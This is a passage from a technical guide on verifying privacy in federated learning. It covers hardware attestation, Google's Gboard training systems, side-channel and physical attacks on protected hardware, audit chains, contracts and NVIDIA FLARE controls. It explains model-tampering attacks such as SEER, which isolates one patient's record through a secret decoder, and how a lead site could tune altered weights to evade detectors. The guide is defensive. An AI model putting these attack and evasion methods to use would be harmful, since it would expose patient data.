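When the protected environment starts, the processor encrypts its memory and calculates a hash of the firmware, the first program to load. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and the application is hashed in the same way. If the lead site changes one line of the averaging program, the application's hash changes. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the design behind Google's current system, whose firmware is short enough for one expert to review in full.

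In the next step, attestation, the program creates a pair of encryption keys, and the processor signs a report containing the hashes and the public key. AMD or Intel vouches for the processor's signing key. A participant's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it accepts. A valid report establishes which program is running and that the program holds the matching private key. Someone still has to read the source code to determine whether the program behaves well. The build must also be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published code gets the same hash.

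In a large system, data passes through too many machines for a phone to check them all. In Eichner and colleagues' design, the phone checks only a key service, which they call the ledger. The phone encrypts its data so that only the key service can unlock it, and attaches an access policy that lists which programs may process the data, with what settings and how many times. To get the data, a program must send the key service its own attestation report. If the report doesn't match the policy, the key service does not release the key. The encryption ties the policy to the data, so the lead site cannot swap in a looser policy later.

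The limit on repeated use keeps the lead site from removing most or all of the noise. Suppose the three hospitals' updates are again 4, 7 and 1, and the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to their total. If the lead site could run the program 100 times and average the results, the standard deviation of the noise would fall to 0.3. Reusing the same noise in every run would be no safer. If that noise were 2, a run with all three hospitals would give 14 and a run without hospital C would give 13, and the difference would be C's update. The key service therefore records every use, and the design prevents the operator from restoring an earlier version of that record. When the key service deletes a key, all data encrypted with it becomes unreadable, including any copies in forgotten backups.

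A dishonest lead site might still show auditors a harmless policy and send a different one to a single target. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google's phones guard against this by uploading data only if the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log called Rekor. The log is designed so that nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed. A lead site can still approve a harmful program, but it has to publish the program first, which helps only if somebody reads the log.

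Van Overveldt and Ramage also show how much privacy participants can gain from verification. Google wanted to find new words that people type on Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the older method, phones added their own noise, which gave an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual reports. The newer method adds noise centrally in a way that outsiders can verify, and its $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1 per device per week.

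### Google's 2026 keyboard system

In September 2026, Google extended this design from counting words to training models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system for Gboard's language models. Each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once, and protected environments on Google's servers do all the training, including calculating the updates that phones used to calculate. The access policy contains the full text of the training program. One environment runs that program and assigns work to other environments after checking their attestation.

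The system also has to recover from crashes without weakening the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. It may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the round 200 model again with fresh noise.

The new system reaches more phones. For a Japanese model, the older system trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. It never offered a task to 20.5 million of the others, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. A phone now only has to be available long enough to encrypt and send its data.

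Having all the data in advance also lets the server spread out each phone's contributions. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it took about 1,815 rounds to use them all. In 5,000 rounds, no phone contributed more than three times, compared with up to eight in the older system. When each phone contributes less often, the server can add less noise for the same privacy. To meet one privacy target, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the older one would have needed 9.54.

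Google then tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a privacy budget of $\rho=0.215$, about a third of the production model's 0.641. Typing speed and the share of words that people changed stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months. With $\delta=0.00001$, the previous section's formula converts these budgets to $\varepsilon$ values of about 3.4 for the new model and 6.1 for the old one, so the improvement looks smaller on this more familiar scale.

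The largest model trained with the system so far has 10 million parameters, slightly fewer than ResNet18, a common image model. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environments. The system is therefore not yet evidence that a hospital network could train a large language model this way.

The guarantee has limits. Google can see which uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. The author of a training program can load private code while it runs, and auditors can see only how the public program uses that code. The author is also responsible for making the released results anonymous, because the system would run a program that adds too little noise exactly as written.

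### Encrypted records leave the device

Federated learning began as a way to train on data without moving it. In Google's new system, the training data leaves the phone in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues justify this with a newer definition of federated learning, which requires participants to keep control of their data and of the programs that may use it, wherever the computing takes place.

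Phone owners previously had no way to verify what Google's server did with their updates. Outsiders can now inspect the server's programs, but owners have to trust the processors and the companies that make them. They also still depend on Google's software on the phone to encrypt the data and check the log. If the protection failed, an attacker could read the training examples directly, without reconstructing them from updates. Millions of uploads would be exposed together, although only until their keys expired, and Google enforces that expiry on a best-effort basis.

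Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works or the rest of the platform is honest, so an attack would need both a flaw in the chip and an insider willing to exploit it. That is better than relying on the operator's honesty alone, but the two failures are not independent, because a dishonest operator has a motive to look for a flaw and physical access to the machine.

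The trade-off seems reasonable for phones, but hospitals can do better by keeping their records on site and using protected hardware only to combine updates, as the brain tumour federation did. If the hardware's protection failed, it would then expose updates instead of scans.

### What the hardware fails to hide

The operator of a protected environment cannot read its memory, but can see which parts a program uses. Suppose a program looks up each word of a message in a table. Different words are stored at different addresses, so the pattern of lookups can reveal the message even though the table is encrypted. Engineers call this indirect route for leaking information a side channel.

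Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (*SNPeek*, 2025) measured such leaks on AMD processors. They tested a program, deployed by Google, that finds the most common items across many phones. The program's behaviour depended on the data, which left it open to attack. A lead site could make the leak worse by adding fake participants with data designed for the purpose. In another test, a program inside the environment deliberately passed data to the operator at 497 kilobits per second. At that speed, a 44-megabyte update would take about 12 minutes to leak. This second attack requires the attacker's own code inside the environment, so auditors should be wary of private code that a lead site loads during training.

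Intel processors leak too. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) attacked language models as the software split users' prompts into tokens. By watching the table lookups once, the operator could reconstruct prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for one model and 94.2% for another. Neither study attacked Google's training system, which also handles text inside protected environments.

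Averaging should be safer than processing text, because the program can read every weight in the same order whatever its value. But Zhang and colleagues found that even programs with a fixed pattern of memory use can leak information on AMD processors. The processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, so the operator can see when the value there changes.

Someone who can open the server may also be able to extract the keys used in attestation. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University did this by placing a device costing under $1,000 between a processor and its memory, an attack called TEE.fail. With such a key, a lead site could run any program on an unprotected machine and still produce a report that named the approved one. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged report containing nonsensical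 hashes passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

The chip makers AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) and Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) both say that their products do not protect against physical attacks. This matters a great deal when the server is in the lead site's own office.

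An attacker may be able to forge attestation reports without physically opening the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. An operator with full control of the machine could load old firmware, extract the secret and forge reports for any firmware version, including the latest. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw the company had already disclosed. A network should stop accepting attestation from Milan processors.

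Participants also depend on chip makers to find and fix faults in designs that outsiders can only partly inspect. According to a Google review, earlier joint assessments by Google and Intel and by Microsoft and Intel each found several vulnerabilities in the software behind Intel's protected environments.

### How far the replies go

Developers can close some side channels by rewriting a program so that its memory use looks the same for all data. Hornetz and colleagues did this for the step that splits text into tokens and found the slowdown acceptable. According to Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026), software inside the environment can prevent this type of attack if developers follow Intel's guidance. Each network is therefore responsible for testing its own programs.

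It helps against physical attacks if the lead site rents protected machines from a cloud company with no interest in the model, because the lead site's staff then cannot attach a device to the memory. The participants have to trust the cloud company not to help the lead site.

Encryption can add a layer of protection beyond hardware. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels, which is why Google's May 2026 analytics protocol does not rely on hardware alone. Encryption suits a server that needs only a sum, but a server that trains on the records themselves, as Gboard's now does, has to decrypt them somewhere.

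Even imperfect hardware helps protect against a careless lead site, because staff cannot come across updates in a log or shared folder if the updates never leave the environment unencrypted. A dishonest lead site would have to attack the environment to read the updates, whereas on an ordinary server it could open a file.

### Checking each step without relying on secrecy

Many of these attacks steal secrets, but a network can verify a calculation without keeping it secret. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) uses "exclaves", environments whose contents the operator may read but cannot alter. The only secret is the record-signing key, which the full design keeps in a separate security processor.

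Each task, such as local training or averaging, runs in its own exclave. When the task finishes, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the inputs, the program and the output. An auditor links the records wherever one task's output matches another's input and checks that the chain is complete.

Suppose the updates from hospitals A, B and C have the hashes 7f, 2c and e1 (real ones are much longer). If the lead site's averaging record lists only 7f and 2c as inputs, the lead site left out hospital C. If hospital A trained on a model with hash 9b while the others trained on one with hash 4d, the lead site sent out different models. If the hash of the released model doesn't match the output of the final step, someone changed the model after training, perhaps to add a backdoor. The auditor needs only the hashes, so it doesn't see the updates themselves, as it would if it recomputed the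 average.

In tests with one server and four participants, ExclaveFL slowed training by less than 12% compared with unprotected training. Ten rounds of training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, took 3 hours and 18 minutes instead of 2 hours and 59 minutes. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds. Moving the larger models between separate machines accounted for much of their extra training time.

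Auditing is also quick. With ten participants and 100 rounds, checking the signatures and building the chain took 0.2 seconds. With 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, it took 19 seconds and used 162 megabytes of storage. ExclaveFL detects misconduct but does not prevent it, and an altered model can expose patient records in a single round, so a hospital could use this speed to check the audit record behind each global model before training on it.

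The system does not hide updates, so a network that distrusts its lead site would need secure aggregation as well. A lead site can also withhold records. The auditor would see the gap but not what happened in it, so the network should treat a missing record as a failed audit. The records can show that a hospital used the same data throughout, but not that the data were sound.

The prototype is weaker than the full design because Guo and colleagues could not change AMD's firmware. Instead, software on the main processor signs the records. This software shares parts of that processor with programs that an attacker may control, which leaves some risk of side-channel attacks. Moving the signing key to the security processor would remove that risk, but Shen and Qin's attack on Milan chips compromises this kind of key. Some machines in the ExclaveFL tests use Milan chips.

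### Cryptographic proofs of correct aggregation

A cryptographic proof can verify the lead site's computation without relying on chips. Each participant publishes a commitment, a number that fixes its update without revealing it, and anyone can check the lead site's total against the commitments.

The small numbers from the section on secure aggregation, base 2 and prime 11, show the principle. Hospital A's update is 4, so it publishes the remainder when $2^4$ is divided by 11, which is 5. Hospital B's update of 7 gives 7, and hospital C's update of 1 gives 2. Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so the product of the three commitments must match the total:

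$$5\times7\times2=70\equiv4,\qquad 2^{12}=4096\equiv4 \pmod{11}$$

If the lead site leaves out hospital C and reports 11, the check gives $2^{11}\equiv2$, which doesn't match. Real systems use very large numbers so that a false total cannot wrap around to the correct result and pass the check. They also mix a random number into each commitment, because otherwise anyone could work out an update by trying likely values.

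The work needed for verification depends on what the lead site has to prove. Sums take relatively little work to check, even for millions of participants, as WillowFold showed. Proofs for arbitrary programs take far more. Guo and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a result without revealing the inputs, increase computing by orders of magnitude.

Their timings suggest that such proofs might be practical for averaging but hardly for local training. In the unprotected GPT-2 run, averaging took 9 seconds in total and local training took 8,387. If proofs multiplied both times by 1,000, averaging would take two and a half hours and training 97 days. The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, so a network should measure how much time proofs add on its own model before choosing this method.

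| | Protected environment with a key service | Signed record of each step | Cryptographic proof of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides updates from the lead site | Yes, unless the hardware leaks | No | Yes, if combined with secure aggregation |
| Effect on a dishonest lead site | Unapproved programs cannot get the data | The auditor finds the deviation afterwards | Participants can reject a false total |
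| What participants must trust | The chip, its maker and whoever has physical access | The chip's signing key and its control over changes to memory | The cryptography and the register of participants |
| Main cost | Special servers and public code | Under 12% of training speed in tests | Low for sums, very high for whole training programs |

A valid proof of the sum does not rule out model inconsistency, so participants still need to compare hashes of the global model.

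### What an auditor should ask to see

The auditor should be able to reproduce the evidence without the lead site's help.

1. The source code and build instructions for every program that handles updates or records. The auditor compiles the code and compares the hashes with those in the attestation reports.

2. The attestation reports, with the model, identity and firmware version of each processor. The auditor checks the signatures against the chip maker's certificates and rejects processors with known forgeries, such as EPYC Milan. Accepting only listed processors makes a key stolen from another machine less useful.

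3. Every access policy in the public log, compared with the policies that participants' own software accepted. The auditor should read what each program may release and how often, and ask for any private code that it loads while running.

4. A demonstration of refusal. The lead site changes one harmless line of the averaging program and asks for the key, and the key service should turn it down. Participants' software should likewise refuse to send anything under a policy that is missing from the log.

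5. The chain of hashes from each participant's update to the released model, or a proof of the sum for every round. Each hospital confirms the hash of what it sent and received. If the network uses central noise, the auditor also checks the budget spent and looks for restarts that released a result twice.

6. A list of everyone who can physically reach the servers, and the name of the company that employs them.

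7. An outside test for side channels, including what the testers left out. When NCC Group assessed Private AI Compute, a related Google service, it found a timing leak that could identify users under certain conditions, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Google rated the risk as low because many people use the system at once. A network of three hospitals could not give that answer.

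## What participants can inspect, refuse and require by contract

An auditor can establish what the lead site's server did, but a hospital also has control over its own participation. Training on its patients' data cannot begin until the hospital signs an agreement, connects a computer and accepts a job, and the resulting model update stays on that computer until sent.

### Terms to settle before joining

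Guidance on these agreements is still sparse. *A scoping review of the governance of federated learning in healthcare* (Eden, Chukwudi and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 studies and found that the field lacked comprehensive governance frameworks, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025). Another review, *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, found that only 16 of 38 studies explicitly discussed governance.

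In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) recommend a written federation agreement and say that even a two-site network has to settle several issues in advance. The agreement should cover each party's legal role, access to code and models, incident reports, and what happens when a patient or hospital withdraws.

A hospital should find out who can admit members, since a lead site with that power could enrol fake participants. In NVIDIA FLARE, a person called the Project Admin creates the credentials for every server, hospital and user. These include each party's private key, according to NVIDIA's *Identity Security*. A Project Admin who kept copies could impersonate a hospital. If the hospitals do not fully trust the lead site, someone outside it should hold this role. FLARE's certificates expire within 360 days, so the network can review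 its membership whenever it renews them.

The agreement should also treat contributing to a model and using it as separate rights. Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026), in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration*, tested software that enforces this separation. Hospitals A and B formed a simulated network, and hospital C joined with permission to submit updates but not to use the resulting model. A gateway allowed or denied each request in about a millisecond and signed a record of the decision. Hospital C's updates raised the average share of cancer-related tissue images that the model classified correctly from 50.2% to 67.4%, but the gateway still refused to let hospital C use the model.

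The team divided a public image collection among simulated hospitals, so the size of the gain may differ in a real network. Even so, a hospital should settle its right to use the model before it sends its first update, because it has little to bargain with afterwards. NVIDIA leaves ownership to the parties' contracts, which may, for example, let everyone share the model or give it to whoever supplied the starting version.

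### Legal roles and personal data

European data protection law distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, which follow a controller's instructions. Jacquemin (2026) explains in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* that these roles depend on who makes the decisions, not on where the data stays. A lead hospital that chooses the research question and the architecture with the other hospitals is probably a joint controller with them. A company that only runs the server on their instructions is probably a processor. If that company began studying the updates for its own research, it would become a controller for that work, even if the contract called it a processor.

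Joint controllers have to agree who informs patients, who answers their requests and who secures each system. Patients can still exercise their rights against any of them.

A lead site might argue that the updates it receives are not personal data for it, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that records with names replaced by codes may not count as personal data for a party that cannot link them back to people. Jacquemin still advises caution and cites reviewers who argue that updates will often count as personal data, while the status of the combined model is less certain. The EU guidance discussed earlier requires the controller to assess this case by case when it designs the system.

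NVIDIA says that networks usually have no specific data use agreement because the records never leave the hospital. The evidence on gradient inversion makes that a poor reason to go without one. The agreement should treat every update as personal data and give the lead site a deadline for deleting it, ideally the end of the round.

The contract should give the lead site a deadline for reporting breaches. Under European law, a controller generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, so the lead site should alert the hospitals within hours.

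### What survives withdrawal

A hospital that leaves the network can take its records offline, but its past updates have already shaped the model. Ellrott and colleagues recommend that networks plan for federated unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. They also recommend that networks test whether they can return to an earlier checkpoint.

Going back to a checkpoint loses less training when the problem began late. If a hospital joined in round 60 of 73 and then withdrew, the network would lose 14 rounds. If a patient's record had been in the training data since round 1, only the starting model would be free of it. Some unlearning methods need the old updates, which the lead site should have deleted, so each hospital should keep copies of its own updates.

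The agreement should state whether a departing hospital may keep using the model and how long it may audit the rounds it took part in. It should also state whether the lead site may release a model that contains the hospital's contribution.

Many agreements will forbid attempts to identify patients, so they need an exception for security tests. Without one, a hospital that tested the network's model with gradient inversion would break the contract. The parties should also limit computing use, because each hospital runs the jobs on its own machines. Ellrott and colleagues warn that uncontrolled jobs could leave a hospital with a large cloud bill. FLARE comes without a warranty, so the parties have to specify in the contract who is responsible if it fails.

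### Reviewing a job before it runs

Bottomly and colleagues list the files a hospital should review in a FLARE network, including the rules on who may do what, the privacy settings, the server and client configurations, and evidence from tests of the model. For high-risk data, they also want hospitals to vet the people who administer the network.

Ellrott and colleagues recommend fixing the versions of the code and data before a large training run, using version numbers, dates or hashes. A hash is the safest of these, because a lead site could change the program without changing its version number.

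The hospital should build the model from its own reviewed copy of the architecture and accept nothing but weights from the lead site. Wang and Li point out that if the lead site's file contains an extra layer, common machine-learning software will then either report an error or ignore the layer. This blocks attacks that insert a layer to capture records, but not if the lead site also supplies the architecture and nobody reads it.

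Hospitals should also compare hashes of the incoming weights before training starts. If they wait until the next day, they may learn about an altered model only after sending their updates.

Custom code is likely to cause arguments because local approval slows the lead site's repairs. The agreement can limit the delay by giving hospitals a fixed time, such as two working days, to approve or reject a change. Bottomly and colleagues add that custom code creates a risk for the lead site, because an intruder at one hospital could read confidential code or alter it to attack the model.

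### What a hospital can block in NVIDIA FLARE

Before version 2.2.1, the FLARE server enforced a single set of permissions for the whole network. Now each hospital's software enforces that hospital's rules. Even after the server accepts a job, the hospital's computer checks it again before running it and can refuse it without the lead site's consent.

| Local control | What the hospital can block | Main gap |
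|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Jobs from certain people or organisations, custom code, remote commands | Commands that run only on the server, such as downloading results |
| List of allowed components | Any program component that is not on the list | FLARE skips the list if the hospital allows the job's custom code |
| Filter on incoming models | A model that fails the hospital's own check | Alterations that the check does not recognise |
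| Filter on outgoing results | Information that the hospital does not want to send | The job's own filters run afterwards |

NVIDIA's sample permissions let researchers from other organisations submit jobs, but not custom code. They also let the Project Admin do anything at the site. If the Project Admin works at the lead site, a hospital that copies the sample gives the lead site the access the hospital meant to restrict.

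According to NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management*, a hospital's privacy filters apply to every job, unlike those that researchers add to a single job. But FLARE supplies only a sample privacy file, and the software applies no privacy controls unless the hospital creates a real one. The sample checks incoming models only for jobs labelled "public", not for jobs on private data. The label comes with the job, so the hospital should make sure that a "public" job cannot open private records.

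The order of the filters also matters, because a job's custom filter runs after the hospital's own. The hospital's filter might add noise to an update, but the job's filter could then replace the result with something else. A hospital therefore cannot rely on its outgoing filter if it also runs custom code that nobody has reviewed.

The list of allowed components is safer by default. NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection* explains that a job without custom code fails if the hospital has no list. With NVIDIA's standard list, FLARE would reject a job that tried to start another program on the hospital's computer. NVIDIA says the list does not replace a proper review of each job.

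A hospital should test these controls by submitting jobs that its software ought to refuse. If the network uses other software, such as OpenFL or Flower, the hospital should ask whose computer enforces the rules and what happens if a settings file is missing.

### Looking for signs of an altered model

A hospital can approve harmless code and still receive model weights that make its update reveal patient records. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that participants could detect every earlier attack of this kind that relied on either of two widely used techniques.

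In one technique, the lead site makes the early layers of an image model pass the picture through unchanged, so a later layer can capture it. A normal 3 × 3 filter combines nine neighbouring pixels, but a pass-through filter has one nonzero weight and eight zeros. In ResNet18, the lead site would have to set about 98% of the weights this way, which a simple search would reveal.

The other technique suppresses the gradients of all but one record in a batch. To detect it, Garov and colleagues compare the length of the largest gradient in each layer with the combined length of the others. If $g_i$ is the gradient from record $i$, the score is

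$$\text{D-SNR}=\max_{\text{layers}}\;\frac{\max_i\lVert g_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert-\max_i\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

If a batch has four records whose gradients all have length 1, the score is 1 divided by 3, or 0.33. If an altered model shrinks three of the gradients to 0.01 and makes the fourth 2, the score is 2 divided by 0.03, or about 67. The hospital can calculate the score before it sends anything.

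In tests, the score was unusually high whenever the attack worked. When the researchers weakened the attack enough to bring the score into the normal range, they could no longer recover the record. Some honest models also scored high, for example after fitting their training data too closely. Garov and colleagues recommend skipping the round then too, because the update would expose a patient even if the lead site meant no harm.

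Wang and Li treat a score above 1 as a sign of an attack, but two records with equal gradients already give a score of 1, and a batch of one record gives an infinite score. A hospital with very small batches would get constant alarms. These would be warranted, because its updates reveal a lot about each patient.

The score misses some attacks. It stayed close to zero when Wang and Li tested an attack that adds a layer to sort images, for example by brightness. That attack separates many records at once, so no single gradient dominates. Another sign of this attack is that every neuron in the added layer has the same weights. The search for pass-through filters would also miss *ARES*, the 2026 attack described earlier, because *ARES* recovers images from models whose first layer has random weights.

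### The counterexample: SEER

Garov and colleagues then built an attack, SEER, to avoid both checks. The lead site trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, using its own data that is similar to the participants' data. The decoder learns to cancel the gradients of all records except one with a chosen property, such as the darkest image in the batch, and to reconstruct that record from the remaining gradient.

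A small example shows why the score stays normal. Suppose the model has only two weights. The darkest image produces the gradient (2, 1), and each of the other three images in the batch produces (1, 2). All four gradients have the same length, so the score is 0.33, as in an honest batch. The hospital sends their sum, (5, 7). The secret decoder doubles the first number and subtracts the second. This gives 0 for each ordinary image and 3 for the darkest one, so the sum also gives

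$$2\times5-7=3$$

The lead site has isolated the darkest image's contribution, but the hospital cannot see this without knowing the decoder. In the real attack, the weights come from ordinary training, so they show no obvious signs of tampering.

SEER recovered images from batches of up to 512. Its success depends partly on batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using the whole batch. In models with these layers, SEER isolated a single image more than 90% of the time. Without them, the lead site has to choose a fixed brightness limit in advance, and exactly one image falls below it in at most about 37% of large batches. SEER also works against secure aggregation, although its rate of isolating a single image then falls towards 37%.

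Wang and Li argue that this makes SEER impractical, because many modern models use other kinds of normalisation. But a 37% chance of isolating an image in each round is still a serious risk for a hospital that takes part in many rounds. If the lead site recovered every image it isolated, it would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one image over five independent rounds.

Their other argument is stronger. SEER is designed for a gradient from a single training step, but most hospitals train for many steps before sending an update. Each step changes the weights that the lead site prepared and makes the decoder less accurate. Wang and Li cite evidence that the attack weakens considerably after as few as five rounds of single-step training. They did not test the attack with many training steps within one round. A lead site could also send freshly prepared weights every round.

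### How *Hear No Evil* checks a model

Wang and Li also propose a detector that does not need to know which attack the lead site is using. When the hospital receives the global model, it follows these steps:

1. It picks 128 of its own records at random and trains a copy of the model on them for five steps. Nothing leaves the hospital during this warm-up.

2. It watches the layers that attackers most often alter. These are the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer, up to three batch normalisation layers, and the first and last attention layers in a language model or vision transformer.

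3. After each step, it records the average, spread and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in those layers. For batch normalisation, it records the layer's output instead.

4. It compares each new figure with the earlier ones. If the change is too large for any figure, the hospital skips the round.

The comparison uses the z-score, which is the new value's distance from the average of the earlier values, divided by their standard deviation. When the earlier values are almost identical, even a modest change can produce a very large score. For example, if a layer's average weight was 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501 in the first three steps, the standard deviation is 0.001, and a fourth value of 0.520 would have a z-score of 20.

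The check took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so speed is no obstacle.

There is much less evidence that it works. Wang and Li report detailed results for one attack, which alters the last layer of ResNet18 so that one record dominates the update. After a single warm-up step, the score for the average of that layer's biases was about 98 billion. Without an attack, the highest scores stayed below 4,000 throughout training. But the score for the spread of the altered layer's weights was only 2,160, which is within that range. Detection therefore depends on which figures the hospital watches and where it sets the limit, and Wang and Li do not say what limit they used.

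The same attack is easy to detect with the older score, which rises from 0.027 to infinity. Wang and Li designed the batch normalisation check with SEER in mind, but they report no result for SEER. They also tested the honest model only in ordinary central training. In a federated network, averaging updates from different hospitals could cause larger jumps. These results do not support their claim that the detector can defend against every known attack of this kind.

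False alarms could be a problem in a long project. If a detector wrongly rejected 1% of honest models, a hospital would have a 52% chance of at least one false alarm over 73 rounds. Each network should measure its detector's false alarm rate in a trial with public data before deciding how to respond to warnings.

### When the lead site knows the detector

A lead site can read the same papers as the hospitals, so it could run the detector on its own data while preparing an altered model and adjust the weights until the warning disappeared. Since *Hear No Evil* monitors only a few layers, the lead site could also try changing other layers. Neither paper tests an attacker who adapts to the warm-up check, but the backdoor searches described earlier failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to evade them.

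A hospital can make this harder by keeping its limits secret and changing which layers it watches. It can also test the incoming model on its own patients' data before training. This test would expose a crude alteration like the one in *MineGrad*, but a lead site could try to alter the model without reducing its accuracy, so a good result does not show that the model is safe.

A detector is a useful extra safeguard, but the hospital should choose its other protections on the assumption that the detector might fail. Comparing hashes and adding noise locally, for example, do not depend on recognising an attack.

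### When to stop

A control prevents a leak only if it acts before the update leaves the hospital. Job approval, outgoing filters and checks on the incoming model can act in time. Contracts, signed records and later audits help establish who was at fault. They may deter a lead site that wants to keep its reputation, but they cannot retrieve an update the site has already copied. Restrictions on using the finished model also depend mainly on the contract. Fenoglio and colleagues' gateway can refuse a request, but it cannot stop someone who has a copy of the weights from running them elsewhere.

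The hospitals should agree on stop conditions before training starts, so that they don't have to argue about a warning while a training round is on hold. Each hospital's software should apply the simpler conditions automatically.

| What the hospital finds | What it does at once | What has to happen before it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Its model has a different hash from another hospital's | Sends nothing and keeps the file | The hospitals confirm directly that they all have the same model |
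| The code, architecture or privacy settings do not match the approved version | Rejects the job | Its staff review and approve the change |
| Too few independent participants remain in a round with secure aggregation | Withholds its update and its secret shares | Enough independent participants join a new round |
| The detector raises an alarm, or accuracy drops sharply | Sends nothing and asks another hospital to check the same model | Both hospitals accept an innocent explanation |
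| One record dominates the update | Discards the update | A larger batch or another change brings the score down |
| The training computer contacts an unknown address or sends far more data than usual | Disconnects the computer | Security staff find and fix the cause |
| The lead site refuses to provide evidence, or a serious mismatch happens again without explanation | Suspends its membership | The other members investigate and decide whether to replace the lead site |

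Ellrott and colleagues add that the whole network should stop averaging if the performance gap between sites or patient groups exceeds an agreed limit.

A hospital can use these conditions only if the agreement lets it miss rounds without losing its right to the model. Otherwise it may ignore a warning because it fears losing its place in the network. A malicious lead site could also exploit a penalty for missed rounds by sending one hospital a suspicious model, waiting for it to refuse, and then excluding it for not taking part.

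## Choosing between one lead site, several and none

A lead site can exclude a hospital for refusing a suspicious model only if it both averages the models and controls membership. A network can give these powers to different parties, rotate them among its members, or do without a lead site. Rieke and colleagues distinguish trusted networks, where an enforceable agreement binds everyone and few technical countermeasures are needed, from non-trusted ones, which need encryption, verification and traceable actions. Many networks fall in between, because a hospital may trust some members but not others.

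As a hypothetical example, ten hospitals want to train a model to find tumours on chest X-rays. A university hospital has 4,000 cases and a strong technical team. Two private hospitals, which compete for the same patients, have 1,000 cases each. Six public hospitals have 600 each, and a rural hospital with one part-time IT employee has 400.

### One lead site, fixed or rotating

The university hospital is the obvious lead site. If it leads, every other hospital needs only one outgoing connection, which suits the rural hospital. But the university hospital already supplies 40% of the average, and as lead site it would also compute that average and choose the final checkpoint. Without secure aggregation, it would see the other nine updates and could attack them without anyone's help.

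With secure aggregation, the lead site would need other hospitals' help to remove one hospital's masks. Suppose all ten hospitals have checked that they received the same model, someone outside the lead site vouches for their identities, and seven of the ten secret shares are enough to remove a hospital's masks. If the colluding hospitals follow the protocol and only pool what they hold, the lead site needs six helpers. If they break the protocol, three are enough, because the four colluders can tell half of the six honest hospitals that the target has dropped out and the other half that it hasn't, and so collect seven shares of each kind.

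If the university hospital withdraws, training stops. A withdrawal can happen without any dispute, as the brain tumour team's move to another university showed. The other hospitals would still have the latest global model, so one of them could take over quickly if it kept a copy of the code, settings and membership records and had practised the switch.

A neutral third party, such as a national computing centre, could run the same server. It would see the same updates, but it has no patients to favour. Rieke and colleagues call this party an "honest broker" and warn that it may add cost and slow procedures. But it can update the system without involving every member, and the hospitals need not know who else is taking part, which may appeal to the two rivals. With secure aggregation, the centre would need help from seven hospitals, or from four that break the protocol, because it holds no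 shares of its own. Its neutrality also depends on who pays. If the university hospital covers most of the centre's costs, the rivals may reasonably treat the two as one party.

In a rotating design, a different hospital sends out the model and averages the updates in each round. If one hospital drops out, the next takes its turn. No hospital stays in charge for long, but without secure aggregation, after ten rounds every hospital has seen an update from each of the other nine, and the two rivals have seen each other's. Whoever leads the last round can also alter the model before release, so another hospital should check the final average. The rural hospital should probably skip its turn, because its server is the weakest and an intruder would need to break into only one server in the rotation.

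### Two or more servers that each hold part of every update

A hospital can also split its update into random-looking parts and send each part to a different server. Suppose hospitals A, B and C again have the updates 4, 7 and 1:

| | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 31 | −27 | 4 |
| Hospital B | 12 | −5 | 7 |
| Hospital C | −8 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | −23 | 12 |

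Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates. Neither server learns anything about an individual update from its own part, but the two operators can recover any hospital's update if they collude. The hospitals do not have to wait for one another, because each can send its two parts and disconnect.

The choice of operators matters more than the number of servers. Two servers under one administrator offer no more protection than one. The university hospital and the computing centre would be a better pair of operators than the two private hospitals, provided that neither controls the other. The private hospitals are rivals with little reason to cooperate, but both might want to see the university hospital's update, and they could get it by pooling their parts.

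Splitting the updates keeps them secret but does not guarantee a correct result. If server 1 reports 1,035 instead of 35, the sum becomes 1,012, and nobody can tell from the totals which server misreported. The network still needs a way to verify the sum.

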